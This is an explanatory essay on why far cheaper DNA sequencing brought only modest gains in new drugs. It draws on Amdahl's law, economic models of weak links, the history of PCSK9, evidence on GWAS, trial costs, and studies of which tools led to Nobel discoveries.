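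The law is much weaker evidence about DNA sequencing than people often assume, because sequencing became cheap only in 2008, two years before the decline ended. By then, assuming a steady rate, the ratio had already fallen more than eightyfold. A new drug usually takes over ten years to go from the laboratory to approval, so almost none of the drugs approved by 2010 could have started from a cheaply sequenced genome. Approvals since about 2020 are a fairer test, and they have been flat at roughly twice the old level. That is hard to reconcile with the promises made in 2000, but it doesn't show that sequencing was useless.

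The upturn began too soon for cheap sequencing to have caused it, though earlier genetic research may have helped. The OECD essay argues that genetics has made it easier to match a disease's mechanism with the patients who have it, particularly in rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. About half of recent approvals are for rare diseases, and the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen, so a doubling of approvals need not double the benefit.

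Counting approvals also gives every drug equal weight, though most new drugs are only slightly better than the old ones and a few change medicine. The US regulator's yearly list of new drugs excludes vaccines and gene therapies, which a different branch approves, so it omits the COVID-19 vaccines given to billions of people. An approval also requires more evidence than it did in 1950. US companies did not have to prove that a new drug worked until 1962, and regulators and health systems now expect much larger trials. Some of the extra spending therefore pays for better evidence, which benefits patients but is not counted in the ratio.

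These faults cast doubt on the size of the decline more than on its existence. Measures that don't count drugs also worsened, though later. The OECD essay reports that returns on investment in US drug companies have fallen since about 2000. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s, but were smaller than its research spending by the time of the essay.

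## Why can a vastly cheaper step leave the whole process almost as slow?

DNA sequencing became about 170,000 times cheaper in two decades, but finding new drugs did not get much faster. Part of the reason is that in any process with several steps, speeding up one step can save at most the time that step used to take.

### Amdahl's law

Take a project that lasts one unit of time, and suppose one step accounts for a share s of it. The other steps take 1 − s. If a new instrument makes the first step k times faster, that step now takes s/k, and the project takes (1 − s) + s/k. It used to take 1, so the speed-up is

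1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The reason is Amdahl's law. In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer would bring limited gains, because some of a program's work can't be divided among them. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) restates his argument that even an infinite number of processors can't speed up a program by more than one divided by the share of undividable work. Likewise, if one step takes a share s of a research project's time, speeding up that step alone can make the project at most 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

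If the step takes 5 percent of the time and becomes a million times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (0.95 + 0.00000005) ≈ 1.05

If a step takes half the total time, making it vastly faster makes the whole process only about twice as fast. That share is an illustration, not a measurement of a real field. For the microbiologist studying antibiotic resistance, sequencing took three weeks out of thirty, so even an instant sequencer would make the study only 1.11 times as fast.

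The first improvements to a step save the most time. The time saved is s(1 − 1/k), so making the step ten times faster saves 90 percent of the time that eliminating it would save, and making it a hundred times faster saves 99 percent. If a laboratory had kept doing the same projects, the first hundredfold fall in the price of sequencing would have brought nearly all the savings, and the further 1,700-fold fall would have added almost nothing.

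The law works for money as well as time. In the British laboratory that diagnosed rare diseases, if reading the DNA had been free, the bill before overheads would have fallen almost fivefold, a large gain but one a laboratory can make only once. If a step takes half of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, it then takes only an eleventh of the shorter total, so another tenfold improvement speeds up the project by just 9 percent. Crystallographers reached this limit when synchrotrons made measurement fast but they still had to wait for crystals.

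All this assumes that the steps happen one after another. If two steps run at the same time, speeding up the one that finishes first saves no time.

### When one step can make up for another

Amdahl's law also assumes that a project needs a fixed amount of every step. Economists have a more general formula, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For two steps it is

R = ((1 − s)A^θ + sB^θ)^(1/θ)

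R is the rate at which the process produces results. B is the rate of the step that the instrument improves, A is the rate of everything else, and both start at 1. The weight s says how much the improved step matters, and the exponent θ says how well one step can replace the other. Leave A at 1 and raise B to k. With θ = −1, the formula becomes

R = ((1 − s) + s/k)^(−1)

which is Amdahl's law. Other exponents give very different answers for the same millionfold improvement:

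| Exponent θ | How the steps combine | Gain with a weight of 5% | Gain with a weight of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Only the slowest step counts | None | None |
| −1 | Amdahl's law | 1.05 times | 2 times |
| 0 | Cobb-Douglas | 2 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 | Either step can replace the other | 50,000 times | 500,000 times |

As θ approaches zero, the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas case, which economists often use, and R becomes A^(1−s) × B^s. Making a step a million times faster then only about doubles R if that step's exponent is 0.05, because a million to the power 0.05 is about 2. As the improved step gets faster, output grows without limit if θ is zero or above, but the gain has a ceiling if θ is below zero.

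New instruments can replace some slow research steps but not others. Cryo-electron microscopy could replace growing crystals. Sequencing more strains may leave fewer mutations to check, but it can't replace the experiment that tests whether a mutation makes bacteria resistant.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) cites a study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which found that the exponent was below zero in every field and typically about −1. That would make Amdahl's law a good default, but the study looked at how a team's output depends on its members, and instruments may not combine with people in the same way.

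He also suggests asking whether progress exploded when some important task became vastly easier. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but understanding of economics hasn't improved at anything like that rate. The comparison rules out easy replacement but not the Cobb-Douglas case with a small weight, where an enormous improvement in one task would also produce only a modest improvement overall.

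The exponent matters more when the improved step has a larger weight. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) converts estimates of how easily machines replace workers in the US economy into exponents between about −1.2 and −0.14. With exponents in that range, a millionfold improvement in a step with a weight of 5 percent multiplies output by only 1.04 to 1.37. For a step with a weight of 50 percent, the same improvement multiplies output by 1.8 to 54. Predicting the effect of an instrument that does half the work of a research process therefore depends heavily on an exponent that nobody has measured well.

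### Weak links

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and his co-authors apply the same function to the whole economy. They call tasks with a low exponent "weak links", because the worst-performing ones limit the total. An extreme case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal failed, however well its other parts were working. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's point that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but "you and I are not 100 million times more productive". Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) explains that computers invert matrices very fast, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

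Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. They use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), in place of the exponent. If the tasks account for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

With σ = 1/2 this is exactly Amdahl's ceiling. Jones and Tonetti prefer σ = 0.3, an exponent of about −2.3, which makes the weak links limit output even more. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise total output by 2 percent under Amdahl's law and by less than 1 percent under their assumption. For tasks that make up a third of the economy, their rough figure for all the thinking people are paid to do, the gains would be 50 percent under Amdahl's law and just under 20 percent under their assumption.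 Even if machines did 95 percent of all tasks infinitely well, their assumption implies that output would rise to only about 3.6 times its current level.

Their best evidence for a low elasticity is how much businesses spend on computers. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other things, that share would have grown as computing got cheaper, and in the Cobb-Douglas case it would have stayed the same. We would expect it to shrink if production has weak links.

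Jones and Tonetti also estimate what would have happened if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving at the rate they actually did. At least 87 percent of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. By this estimate, improving machines at the tasks they already did would have brought little growth without also giving them new ones. The exact figure is less reliable than the direction of the result, because it depends on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks businesses had automated in each decade, which Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". It also moves from 57 to 134 percent as σ goes from 0.1 to 0.5. They expect AI to follow the same pattern, with the largest gains arriving only when machines can do nearly everything.

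### Better tests or bigger searches?

Drug researchers test many candidates in the laboratory and take a few forward, so their results depend on how well they choose as well as how fast they test. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, argue that the quality of the tests matters far more than the number of candidates. They measure quality by predictive validity, which is how closely a test's ranking of candidates matches how those candidates would rank in patients.

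A simple version shows why. Suppose every candidate has a true value and a test score, both following a bell curve and measured in standard deviations from the average, and let r be the correlation between them. A candidate with score t then has an expected true value of r × t, because part of any high score is luck. If a company tests n candidates and picks the one with the highest score, its expected true value is

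r × m(n)

where m(n) is the average highest score among n candidates. This grows very slowly. It is about 3.24 for a thousand candidates, 3.85 for ten thousand and 4.86 for a million.

With r = 0.5 and a thousand candidates, the company can expect a true value of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62. Testing ten thousand candidates raises this to 1.93, while keeping to a thousand and improving the test to r = 0.6 raises it to 1.94. So a slightly better test helps as much as a search ten times larger. Switching to a cruder test to make a larger search possible can easily leave the company worse off, since a million candidates with r = 0.3 give only 1.46.

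Scannell and Bosley's own model also uses bell curves, but asks what share of the chosen candidates are good enough to succeed:

share = P(score above the cut-off and true value above the bar) / P(score above the cut-off)

A company that tests more candidates can set a higher cut-off. The analysis covered two cases, one in which 1 percent of candidates were good enough and one in which only one in 100,000 was. Across much of the range, raising the correlation by 0.1 improved the share of good choices more than testing ten times as many candidates.

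In the easier case, suppose a company keeps the top thousandth of candidates. With a correlation of 0.5, about 23 percent of those it keeps are good. Testing ten times as many candidates raises this to about 35 percent, and so does improving the correlation to 0.6. With a correlation of 0.2, only about 5 percent are good. Testing ten times as many then raises this to 6 percent, while improving the correlation to 0.3 raises it to 8 percent. Larger searches therefore help least when the test is poor, which is probably when people are most tempted to try them.

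Adding more tests doesn't easily make up for poor ones either. In another calculation, a tenth of the candidates are good and each test passes the top tenth. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 finds one good candidate for every 14 screened, compared with one in 33 for two tests with correlations of 0.7 and one in 70 for three with correlations of 0.6. The single test also leads to fewer false choices. A second test can even make the choices worse if it agrees closely with the first but poorly with results in patients, because the two laboratory tests may share the same mistake.

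The arithmetic is sound, but the comparison leaves out the price. A company can buy a tenfold larger search, but nobody knows what it costs to raise a correlation by 0.1, or even how to tell that it has risen. Scannell and Bosley acknowledge that measuring the correlation precisely would mean giving people many candidates, including the ones that failed in the laboratory. They also report that other shapes of curve sometimes gave different results. If a few candidates are much better than a bell curve would allow, a larger search is more likely to be worth it. The model does show that testing more candidates successfully is no evidence of finding better ones. Whether it also explains the drug industry's record depends on what happened to the tests themselves.

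### What if people use the instrument for something new?

The main objection to Amdahl's law is that it holds the project fixed, while researchers with a better instrument usually change what they do. Computer scientists noticed this first. In the 1980s John Gustafson and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors. If 1 percent of a program cannot be divided among processors, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up on such a machine to 91 times. Gustafson reported a speed-up of 1,016 times on a problem in fluid flow. He explained that people with a bigger computer almost always expand the problem to fill it, and the part that grows is mostly the part that many processors can share.

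This doesn't refute the formula. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* gives the example of a job on ten processors that spends 60 percent of its time on work that can't be divided among them. Gustafson's method gives a speed-up of 4.6, while putting the same 60 percent into Amdahl's law gives 1.6. But the 60 percent was measured on ten processors. On a single processor the other 40 percent would take ten times as long, so the undividable work would be only 13 percent of the total, and Amdahl's law would then also give 4.6. The law holds for any given job, but it is a mistake to use the share from a job that people were doing before the instrument improved.

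Suppose the microbiologist reads five hundred strains instead of two. At the old speed, reading them would take 750 weeks, and the other steps 27. With a sequencer a thousand times faster, the whole study takes less than 28 weeks. That is a speed-up of 28 times, compared with 1.11 times for two strains. Nobody would have spent fifteen years on the slow version, so the sequencer is better described as making a new study possible. But the calculation assumes that the other steps take no longer with five hundred strains than with two. If someone had to spend a week growing and checking each strain, the study would still take almost ten years.

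The weak-links models don't fit such cases well. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks that people have always done, and treat each new technology as a better way of doing one of them, as a tractor is a better way to till soil. That works for farming but applies poorly to the first microscopes, since nobody had been looking at bacteria by a slower method. Jones and Tonetti say they explored a version with new products, which made many of the same predictions, but left it out because it was much more complicated.

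Even when the project stays the same, researchers can spend what they save on the other steps, and Benjamin Jones's model includes this effect. About a third of research spending goes on things other than people's labour. If all of those became infinitely productive, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.5, but Jones's model, with the same exponent of −1, gives 2.25. The time saved on the old step accounts for a factor of 1.5. The other steps also get the whole budget instead of two-thirds of it, which in the model makes them 1.5 times as fast, so the total speed-up is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For a step with only a 5 percent share of spending, respending raises the speed-up much less, from 1.05 to 1.11.

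Lower cost also helps only where more money can speed up the work. A laboratory can hire another technician to grow bacteria, but researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years have to wait five years.

The objection therefore holds when the new project consists mostly of the cheap step, the other steps don't grow with it, and the larger result is worth having. Prenatal testing for Down syndrome met all three conditions, because a laboratory that has counted the DNA fragments has most of the answer the doctor wants. Weather forecasting meets the third condition less well, because a hundred times more computing came with only one more day of useful forecast. Gustafson's speed-up measures how much work the machine does, which can rise a thousandfold while the value of the answer rises far less. The objection is weakest for a new drug, because a company that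 uses cheap sequencing to find ten times as many possible targets still has to test each one, and most of the cost and delay comes after that.

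## What held back medicine after sequencing became cheap?

PCSK9 inhibitors, which lower cholesterol, are among the best examples of drugs that began with human genetics. Their history shows where the years between a gene and an approved drug can go:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Researchers trace very high cholesterol in some French families to a region of chromosome 1 |
| 2003 | French and Canadian researchers find the gene responsible, PCSK9 |
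| 2006 | A US study shows that people born with one broken copy of the gene have much less heart disease |
| About 2009 | Companies first give volunteers an antibody that blocks the PCSK9 protein |
| 2012 | The large final trials begin |
| 2015 | US and European regulators approve two of these antibodies |
| 2017 | A trial in 27,564 patients shows that one of them prevents heart attacks and strokes |

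Researchers spent four years finding the gene, about six working out what it did and making a drug, and six more on trials before approval. They found the gene with older, expensive sequencing. If cheap sequencing had let them find it in a day, approval could have come after about twelve years instead of sixteen.

This was also an unusually easy case. The PCSK9 protein makes liver cells destroy the receptors that clear cholesterol from the blood, so a drug only has to block it. In the 2006 study, black Americans with a broken copy of its gene had 88 percent less coronary heart disease over fifteen years and seemed otherwise healthy, so companies had good reason to expect a drug to work. Amgen raced against Regeneron and its partner Sanofi, and both sides paid for their own sequencing or for access to private databases, as Kao describes in *Charted Territory* (2023). Regulators approved the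 drugs because they lowered cholesterol, without waiting for results on heart attacks. Most genes that researchers have linked to a disease have not led to any drug.

### Knowing the gene is not enough

Doctors have known the exact fault behind some diseases for decades. In 1957 Vernon Ingram showed that sickle-cell disease comes from a change to a single amino acid in haemoglobin, but US regulators did not approve a gene-editing treatment for it until 2023. Researchers found the cystic fibrosis gene in 1989. The first drug to act on its protein arrived in 2012 and suited about 4 percent of patients, and a combination that suits most patients followed in 2019. The most common mutation makes the protein misfold. Chemists had to find some molecules that help it fold and another that helps it work once it reaches the cell's surface, and knowing the gene's sequence did little to help them find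 these.

Common diseases are harder still, because many genes contribute and each usually has a small effect. Most of the variants that genome-wide association studies (GWAS) find lie outside the stretches of DNA that code for proteins, so researchers must work out which gene each variant affects. They must also work out whether a drug should raise or lower that gene's activity, and whether any drug can act on its protein.

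Hermosilla and Lemus (2019), in *Therapeutic Translation of Genomic Science*, tested whether this complexity limited the use of genetic findings. For 1,306 diseases, they counted the new drug projects that companies started each year from 2003 to 2012 and the GWAS results available by the previous year. They judged a disease more complex if researchers had linked it to more genes, and if more other diseases shared those genes. A computer then sorted the diseases into five groups:

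| Complexity | Share of diseases | Average number of linked genes | Extra new projects with 1% more GWAS knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 35% | 4.5 | 1.12% |
| Second | 24% | 41 | 0.74% |
| Third | 21% | 115 | 0.32% |
| Fourth | 14% | 313 | 0.52% |
| Highest | 6% | 1,144 | 0.06% |

The last figure is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates account for the number of patients, spending on drugs, and the number of projects on each disease in the 1990s.

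A surge of interest in a disease might explain the link by bringing both more GWAS papers and more drug projects. To check this, Hermosilla and Lemus shuffled the publication histories among diseases with similar numbers of results. For the two simplest groups, the real estimates were larger than 99 percent of those from the shuffled data. The link also came mostly from papers that reported no industry funding, so companies were probably not just publishing genetic studies of diseases they had already decided to work on.

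The measure of complexity is less convincing, because the number of genes linked to a disease depends partly on how much the disease has been studied. In a heavily studied disease, one more GWAS may add little because companies already have plenty of ideas to pursue, even if the biology is no more complicated. The pattern held when cancer, the most obvious example, was excluded, and when only links published by 2005 were used, but neither check fully removes the problem. The study also counts projects that companies started, and most of those fail.

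Type 2 diabetes shows the same difficulty. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, report that two large GWAS raised the number of genes linked to it from 217 to 862. Approved diabetes drugs act on 4 of the 19 genes in which a single mutation can cause diabetes or a related condition. Among the genes known only from GWAS, they act on one of the original 217 and two of the 645 new ones, or less than half a percent in each case. The newest genes have had no time to lead to drugs, so the yield may improve, but so far the number of useful targets has not quadrupled along with the list.

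### False leads

Companies may also have wasted the new data by following leads that were wrong. This problem is much older than cheap sequencing. Hingorani, Kuan and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics*, estimate how many of the links that laboratory experiments find between a protein and a disease are false:

share of false links = α(1 − γ) / ((1 − β)γ + α(1 − γ))

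An experiment testing whether a protein affects a disease is usually taken to have a 5 percent chance of giving a positive result for a protein that doesn't and an 80 percent chance of detecting one that does. If 100 of our 20,000 or so proteins affect a typical disease, 92.6 percent of the links found this way are false. With 1,000 relevant proteins, the figure is 54 percent. The calculation assumes that researchers choose proteins at random, so it probably overstates the share of false links for people who know their field.

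A GWAS uses a far stricter α of 0.00000005. By the same formula, only about one link in 80,000 should be false. In practice the links are much less reliable, because the formula covers only false links that arise by chance, and researchers can also attribute a real association to the wrong gene.

*Finding Diamonds in the Rough* (Tranchero, 2023) examines what companies did with 17,965 links between genes and diseases that GWAS first reported between 2005 and 2019. Of these links, 84 percent did not reappear in later GWAS of the same disease. After a GWAS reported a link, the number of patent applications whose text mentioned both the gene and the disease rose by 125 percent, compared with pairs that no GWAS had yet reported. About 35 percent of this rise came from applications mentioning links that later studies failed to confirm.

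The design is fairly strong because a GWAS scans the whole genome, so researchers don't choose the genes in advance, and because patent applications for these pairs weren't already rising before the GWAS came out. Companies that had published research on a gene reacted less to news about it, and only companies without that experience significantly increased their patenting on unconfirmed links. The same was true for 9,273 links where the original paper had named the wrong gene. Knowing a gene's biology seems to help a company judge whether a statistical link makes sense.

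One of the unconfirmed links was between heart attacks and a gene called PLA2G7. GlaxoSmithKline was already developing a drug against the gene's protein when a GWAS reported the link in 2010, and other companies then rushed to file patents. In 2014 the drug failed in two trials with nearly 29,000 patients in total, and the other companies stopped pursuing the protein.

Even so, companies chose better than these numbers first suggest. Unconfirmed links made up 84 percent of the total but attracted only 35 percent of the extra patents, so a confirmed link attracted roughly ten times as many as an unconfirmed one. Some unconfirmed links may also be real. When Tranchero also counted GWAS of diseases outside the sample, the confirmed share rose from 16 to 25 percent. And a patent application costs very little compared with a clinical trial. False leads wasted some effort, but companies would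 have had few new drugs even without them.

### The same few genes

Researchers have also been slow to study the genes that sequencing revealed. In 2011 Aled Edwards and colleagues reported in *Nature* that about three-quarters of protein research still focused on the 10 percent of proteins that scientists knew about before the human genome was mapped. In 2024 Reese Richardson and colleagues found that experiments that scan the whole genome do turn up little-studied genes, but scientists tend to leave them out when choosing which results to highlight in a paper. Because scientists make this choice after the experiment, cheaper instruments can't correct it.

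The preference for well-studied genes is partly reasonable. Laboratories can buy antibodies and specially bred mice for a well-studied gene, but may need years to make their own for an obscure one. Tranchero found that companies without experience of a gene were more likely to follow a false lead when other scientists had also studied it little. Avoiding obscure genes can be prudent for each company, even if medicine as a whole would gain from someone taking the risk.

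Nobody has a good estimate of how much this harms patients. Johannes Hoelzemann, Matteo Tranchero and two colleagues call one version of it the streetlight effect, after the man who looks for his keys under the lamppost because the light is better there. In an online game, people who knew the value of one fairly good option were 54 percent less likely to discover the best one than people who knew none of the values. According to the abstract on Tranchero's Wharton School page, the study also found suggestive evidence that data on moderately promising genes delayed valuable genetic discoveries by 1.6 years on average. That delay matters, but it is a small part of the time it takes to develop a drug.

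PCSK9 is an encouraging exception, because it suggests that strong evidence from people can overcome the habit. Hardly anyone had heard of PCSK9 in 2003, but within a few years several large companies were working on it.

### Cheap old drugs and poor disease models

Jack Scannell, who named Eroom's law, attributes the drug industry's decline to its earlier success. According to the OECD essay on the law, companies did well where they had laboratory tests that predicted well how a drug would perform in patients, such as testing antibiotics on infected animals. Companies used those tests to find good drugs, which became cheap after their patents expired. A generic often settles at about a tenth of the original price. Generics have grown from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90 percent now.

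Once a good test has led to a drug that works well and costs almost nothing, any new drug for that disease must compete with it, so companies move to other diseases. The test loses its commercial value because it has already found the drugs it could find. The diseases left over, such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, are those whose tests predict poorly whether a drug will work. Poor tests can stay in use for decades, partly because they never find the drug that would make them unnecessary. Companies also have little reason to pay for better tests, because once a trial has publicly shown that a new approach works, competitors can copy it without having paid for the test that led to it.

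If this is right, cheap sequencing improved a step that was not the main problem. The account also fits the rise in drug approvals since 2010, much of which came from drugs for rare diseases. When one faulty gene causes a disease, researchers can put the same fault into cells or animals and get a fairly good test. They can't easily do that when hundreds of genes each contribute a little to a disease.

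PCSK9 inhibitors show how much harder it is to test and sell a new drug when a good old one exists. Statins already lowered cholesterol for a few dollars a month, while the new antibodies cost over $14,000 a year at launch. In a 2017 trial of one of them, most patients were already taking statins. Over about two years, 11.3 percent of those on placebo had a heart attack, stroke or related event, compared with 9.8 percent of those on the antibody. Detecting such a small difference takes many thousands of patients. Insurers rejected many prescriptions, and the makers later cut their prices by about 60 percent.

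Yet the same example counts against the strongest version of the theory, because companies spent heavily on a new cholesterol drug despite cheap statins, and developed semaglutide despite cheap diabetes drugs. The theory is also hard to test, because generics, stricter regulation and the move towards harder diseases all increased over the same decades, and no study has separated their effects. It plausibly explains a long decline that began well before sequencing became cheap, and it helps explain why sequencing did not simply reverse that decline.

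### The time and cost of trials

Trials are the most familiar explanation. The American trade association BIO and its partners followed drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 and reported these averages:

| Stage | Time | Share that go on to the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I: safety, in a small group | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase II: first real test of whether the drug works | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase III: large trials | 3.3 years | 58% |
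| Review by regulators | 1.3 years | 91% |

Together these stages take ten and a half years, and about 8 percent of the drugs that start phase I reach the market. Kao cites costs of up to $20 million for a phase II trial and between $800 million and $2.6 billion for each approved drug, including failures and the cost of tying up money for so long. In 2024 Aylin Sertkaya and colleagues put the average direct cost of developing a successful drug at $173 million, or $516 million with failures included, so companies spend about twice as much on failed drugs as on the one that works.

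Hingorani and colleagues point out that the decisive experiment, a large trial in patients, comes last, which makes each failure more expensive. Drugs fail at that stage mainly because they lack effect. Much of the cost of trials therefore comes from choosing the wrong targets, and better genetic evidence could reduce it.

The length of a trial depends largely on the disease. The main trial of the first cystic fibrosis drug needed only 161 patients and 48 weeks, because researchers could choose patients with the right mutation and measure their breathing. COVID-19 vaccines, which drew on many years of earlier research, went from a published virus sequence in January 2020 to authorisation that December. Infections were so common that trials produced results within months, and governments paid for factories before the results came in. A trial of a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease over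 several years can't produce results that quickly.

Slow trials can't explain most of the delay, because more than half of it seems to come before the first trial. For drugs that companies began developing because of genetic evidence, Minikel and colleagues cite an average of 13 years from the discovery of the genetic link to the first trial, and 21 years from the discovery to approval. The two averages come from different sources, so the share is only a rough estimate.

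### What genetic evidence has achieved

Sequencing and other genetic research do appear to have improved the odds. Minikel and colleagues took 29,476 combinations of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug projects. They said a combination had genetic support if researchers had linked the target's gene to that disease or a very similar one. For combinations that reached phase I, they then calculated

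relative success = (share approved with genetic support) / (share approved without it)

Drug programs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to succeed as those without it. The advantage was largest in phases II and III, where companies find out whether a drug works, as one would expect if genetics helps to identify the right target. The ratio was highest, at 3.7, for genes in which a single mutation causes a disease, but many of those discoveries owe little to cheap sequencing. For links from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), the ratio was still above 2.

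The figure of 2.6 shouldn't be read as the effect of using genetics, for several reasons. Most of the supporting evidence was found after the drug projects began. Of 38 approved combinations with GWAS support and a known approval date, 18 gained that support only in the year of approval or later. That evidence came too late to guide the companies' choices, though it can still indicate a good target. The program that matched variants to genes was trained on well-understood examples, which may have favoured established drug targets. Genetics has also made most progress in areas such as metabolic disease, where drugs may be easier to develop for other reasons. The figure applies only to targets that companies had already judged worth testing in people, so it doesn't mean that a gene picked from a GWAS has a good chance of leading to a drug.

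Even taken at face value, the advantage barely affects the industry's total, because few projects have it. If a share g of projects has genetic support, and those projects succeed 2.6 times as often, the overall success rate rises by a factor of

1 + g × (2.6 − 1)

Only 4.8 percent of the pairings of drug target and disease in active trials had genetic support, which would raise the overall success rate by about 8 percent. With about fifty approvals a year, that is three or four extra drugs. Doubling the success rate would require genetic support for more than 60 percent of projects.

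Companies have hardly shifted toward drug targets with genetic support. Of the combinations of target and disease still in development, 4.8 percent have genetic support, compared with 4.2 percent of those no longer in development, a difference that could be due to chance. Minikel and colleagues estimate that companies have tested in people only 1.1 percent of the possible combinations with genetic support. Many of the rest involve proteins that no existing kind of drug can reach, or that a drug would have to make more active, which is usually harder than blocking them. Most of the evidence was also less than about five years old at the time of the study. If the average lag of 21 years applies, drugs based on it will mostly arrive around 2040 or later.

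Kao studied whether public genetic data changed what companies did, using 168 large projects that mapped mutations in tumours. The study covers 30,223 combinations of a gene and a type of cancer from 2004 to 2016. Kao compared genes within the same cancer before and after a project revealed mutations in them, so a general rise in interest in, say, breast cancer can't explain the result. Nearly nine in ten of the projects read every gene, so researchers had little chance to favour the promising ones. Once the information was public, private investment in trials for that combination rose by 66 percent.

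That increase is relative to other combinations, so some of it may come from trials that companies would otherwise have run on a different gene. Companies may also have begun to mention a gene in trials they were planning anyway. Kao included only combinations that had appeared in at least two papers before 2004, so we can infer little about neglected genes from the result.

The new trials often tested drugs that were already approved. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Publicly Funded Research Leads to Cancer Drug Trials* describes a 2019 version of Kao's study, which put the overall rise at almost 50 percent. Trials of approved drugs became 140 percent more likely, while there was no apparent effect on trials of previously untested drugs. Finding a second use for a drug can help patients a great deal, but it doesn't add to the count of new drugs used in Eroom's law. Kao's later version estimates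 that $2 billion of mapping leads to four additional cancer drugs. That would be a good return, but four is a small number compared with the hundreds of drugs approved over the same period.

### Was proportional progress ever likely?

The best-supported of these explanations is the gap between finding a gene and knowing how to treat the disease. The evidence includes the difference between simple and complex diseases, the low yield of the diabetes genes, and the decades that passed even when a single known gene caused the disease. This gap also explains much of the long wait before the first trial. The trials themselves are the second-best-supported explanation. Their length and failure rates are well documented, and they delay almost every drug, but they were already slow before sequencing became cheap, and some of their cost comes from poor choices made earlier.

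Scannell's account ranks third. It explains more of the long decline than any other, but the evidence for it is mostly historical. False leads rank lower because the best study of them suggests that companies avoided most of the damage. The neglect of unfamiliar genes ranks last because, although it certainly happens, the only estimate of the delay it causes is tentative, and the estimated delay is short.

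Even without these problems, medical progress would have lagged far behind the fall in the price of sequencing. US regulators approved about 25 new drugs a year before 2010, and a 170,000-fold increase to match the fall in price would mean more than four million a year. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, no matter how many people are sequenced, and Hingorani and colleagues assume that existing kinds of drug could act on about 4,000 of the proteins they code for.

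A higher success rate would have been a more reasonable hope. If every project in trials had genetic support and the 2.6 figure reflected cause and effect, approvals would rise to about 2.4 times their present number. Patients would benefit greatly. This could still happen, but it would take decades, and companies would have to find ways to act on many more of the genes they already know about.

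## Do new tools speed up research in general?

The microscope, crystallography, simulation and sequencing are famous because they worked, so they may make new tools as a group look more useful than they are. To get a more general answer, some researchers have counted discoveries and papers across all of science, and others have looked for moments when a tool suddenly became available to some scientists but not to others.

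### Krauss's count of major discoveries

Alexander Krauss, of the London School of Economics and the Spanish National Research Council, has assembled the best-known count of the methods used in major discoveries. *Redefining the scientific method* (Krauss, 2024) covers all 533 discoveries that won a Nobel Prize in the sciences or economics between 1901 and 2022, plus 228 others from seven books that list the hundred greatest scientists or discoveries. For each of the 761, Krauss recorded which methods the main publication used.

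Krauss's 2026 book, *The Engine of Scientific Discovery*, concludes that every one of these discoveries relied on a new method or tool. A summary on the website AcademicJobs breaks down the Nobel discoveries. In 25 percent of them the discoverers invented the tool and then used it, in 47 percent they took up somebody else's, and in 28 percent the discovery was itself a tool. Krauss also reports that the average wait between a tool and the discovery it made possible has shrunk:

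| Period | Average delay |
|---|---|
| 1800s | 30 years |
| 1900 to 1950 | 21 years |
| 1950 to 2000 | 10 years |
| Most recent | 6 years |

*New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods* (Krauss, 2025) makes a similar claim about whole fields. It traces the origins of more than 350 of them and concludes that how quickly new fields open depends mainly on how quickly people create new tools.

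Krauss's best argument that the tools cause discoveries, rather than just being present, concerns luck. About one in six of the discoveries involved a reported stroke of luck, according to *Predictable serendipity* (2026). Krauss points out that in such cases someone was usually using a powerful tool for the first time, and that other people with the same tool could have made the same finding. X-rays are one of his examples. Somebody else would surely have found them before long, but Kuhn's point about the other laboratories with similar tubes shows that having the tool was not enough.

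### What the count can't show

Krauss's list contains only successes. Suppose scientists invent a thousand new tools, and fifty of them each lead to one major discovery. All fifty discoveries relied on a new tool, yet 95 percent of the tools led to no major discovery. Inventing two thousand tools might produce a hundred discoveries, or only fifty-five. We can't tell which from the list, because it leaves out the tools that failed.

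The search for gravitational waves is a good example. In the 1960s the physicist Joseph Weber built large aluminium cylinders to detect them and announced that he had succeeded, but nobody could confirm his results. The LIGO observatories, which use lasers, detected the waves in 2015, and the discovery won a Nobel Prize two years later. A list of instruments behind prize-winning discoveries includes LIGO but not Weber's cylinders.

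The same gap affects Krauss's advice on making tools. *Discovery tools* (Krauss, 2026) finds that most of the ten tools that led to the most Nobel discoveries cost under $1,000 to develop in today's money. Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929, or $467 now. Half of the inventors were under 35 and not yet professors. This is encouraging for young scientists with small budgets, but Krauss compares the ten mainly with other Nobel discoveries, and nobody has counted the cheap devices that young scientists built and then threw away.

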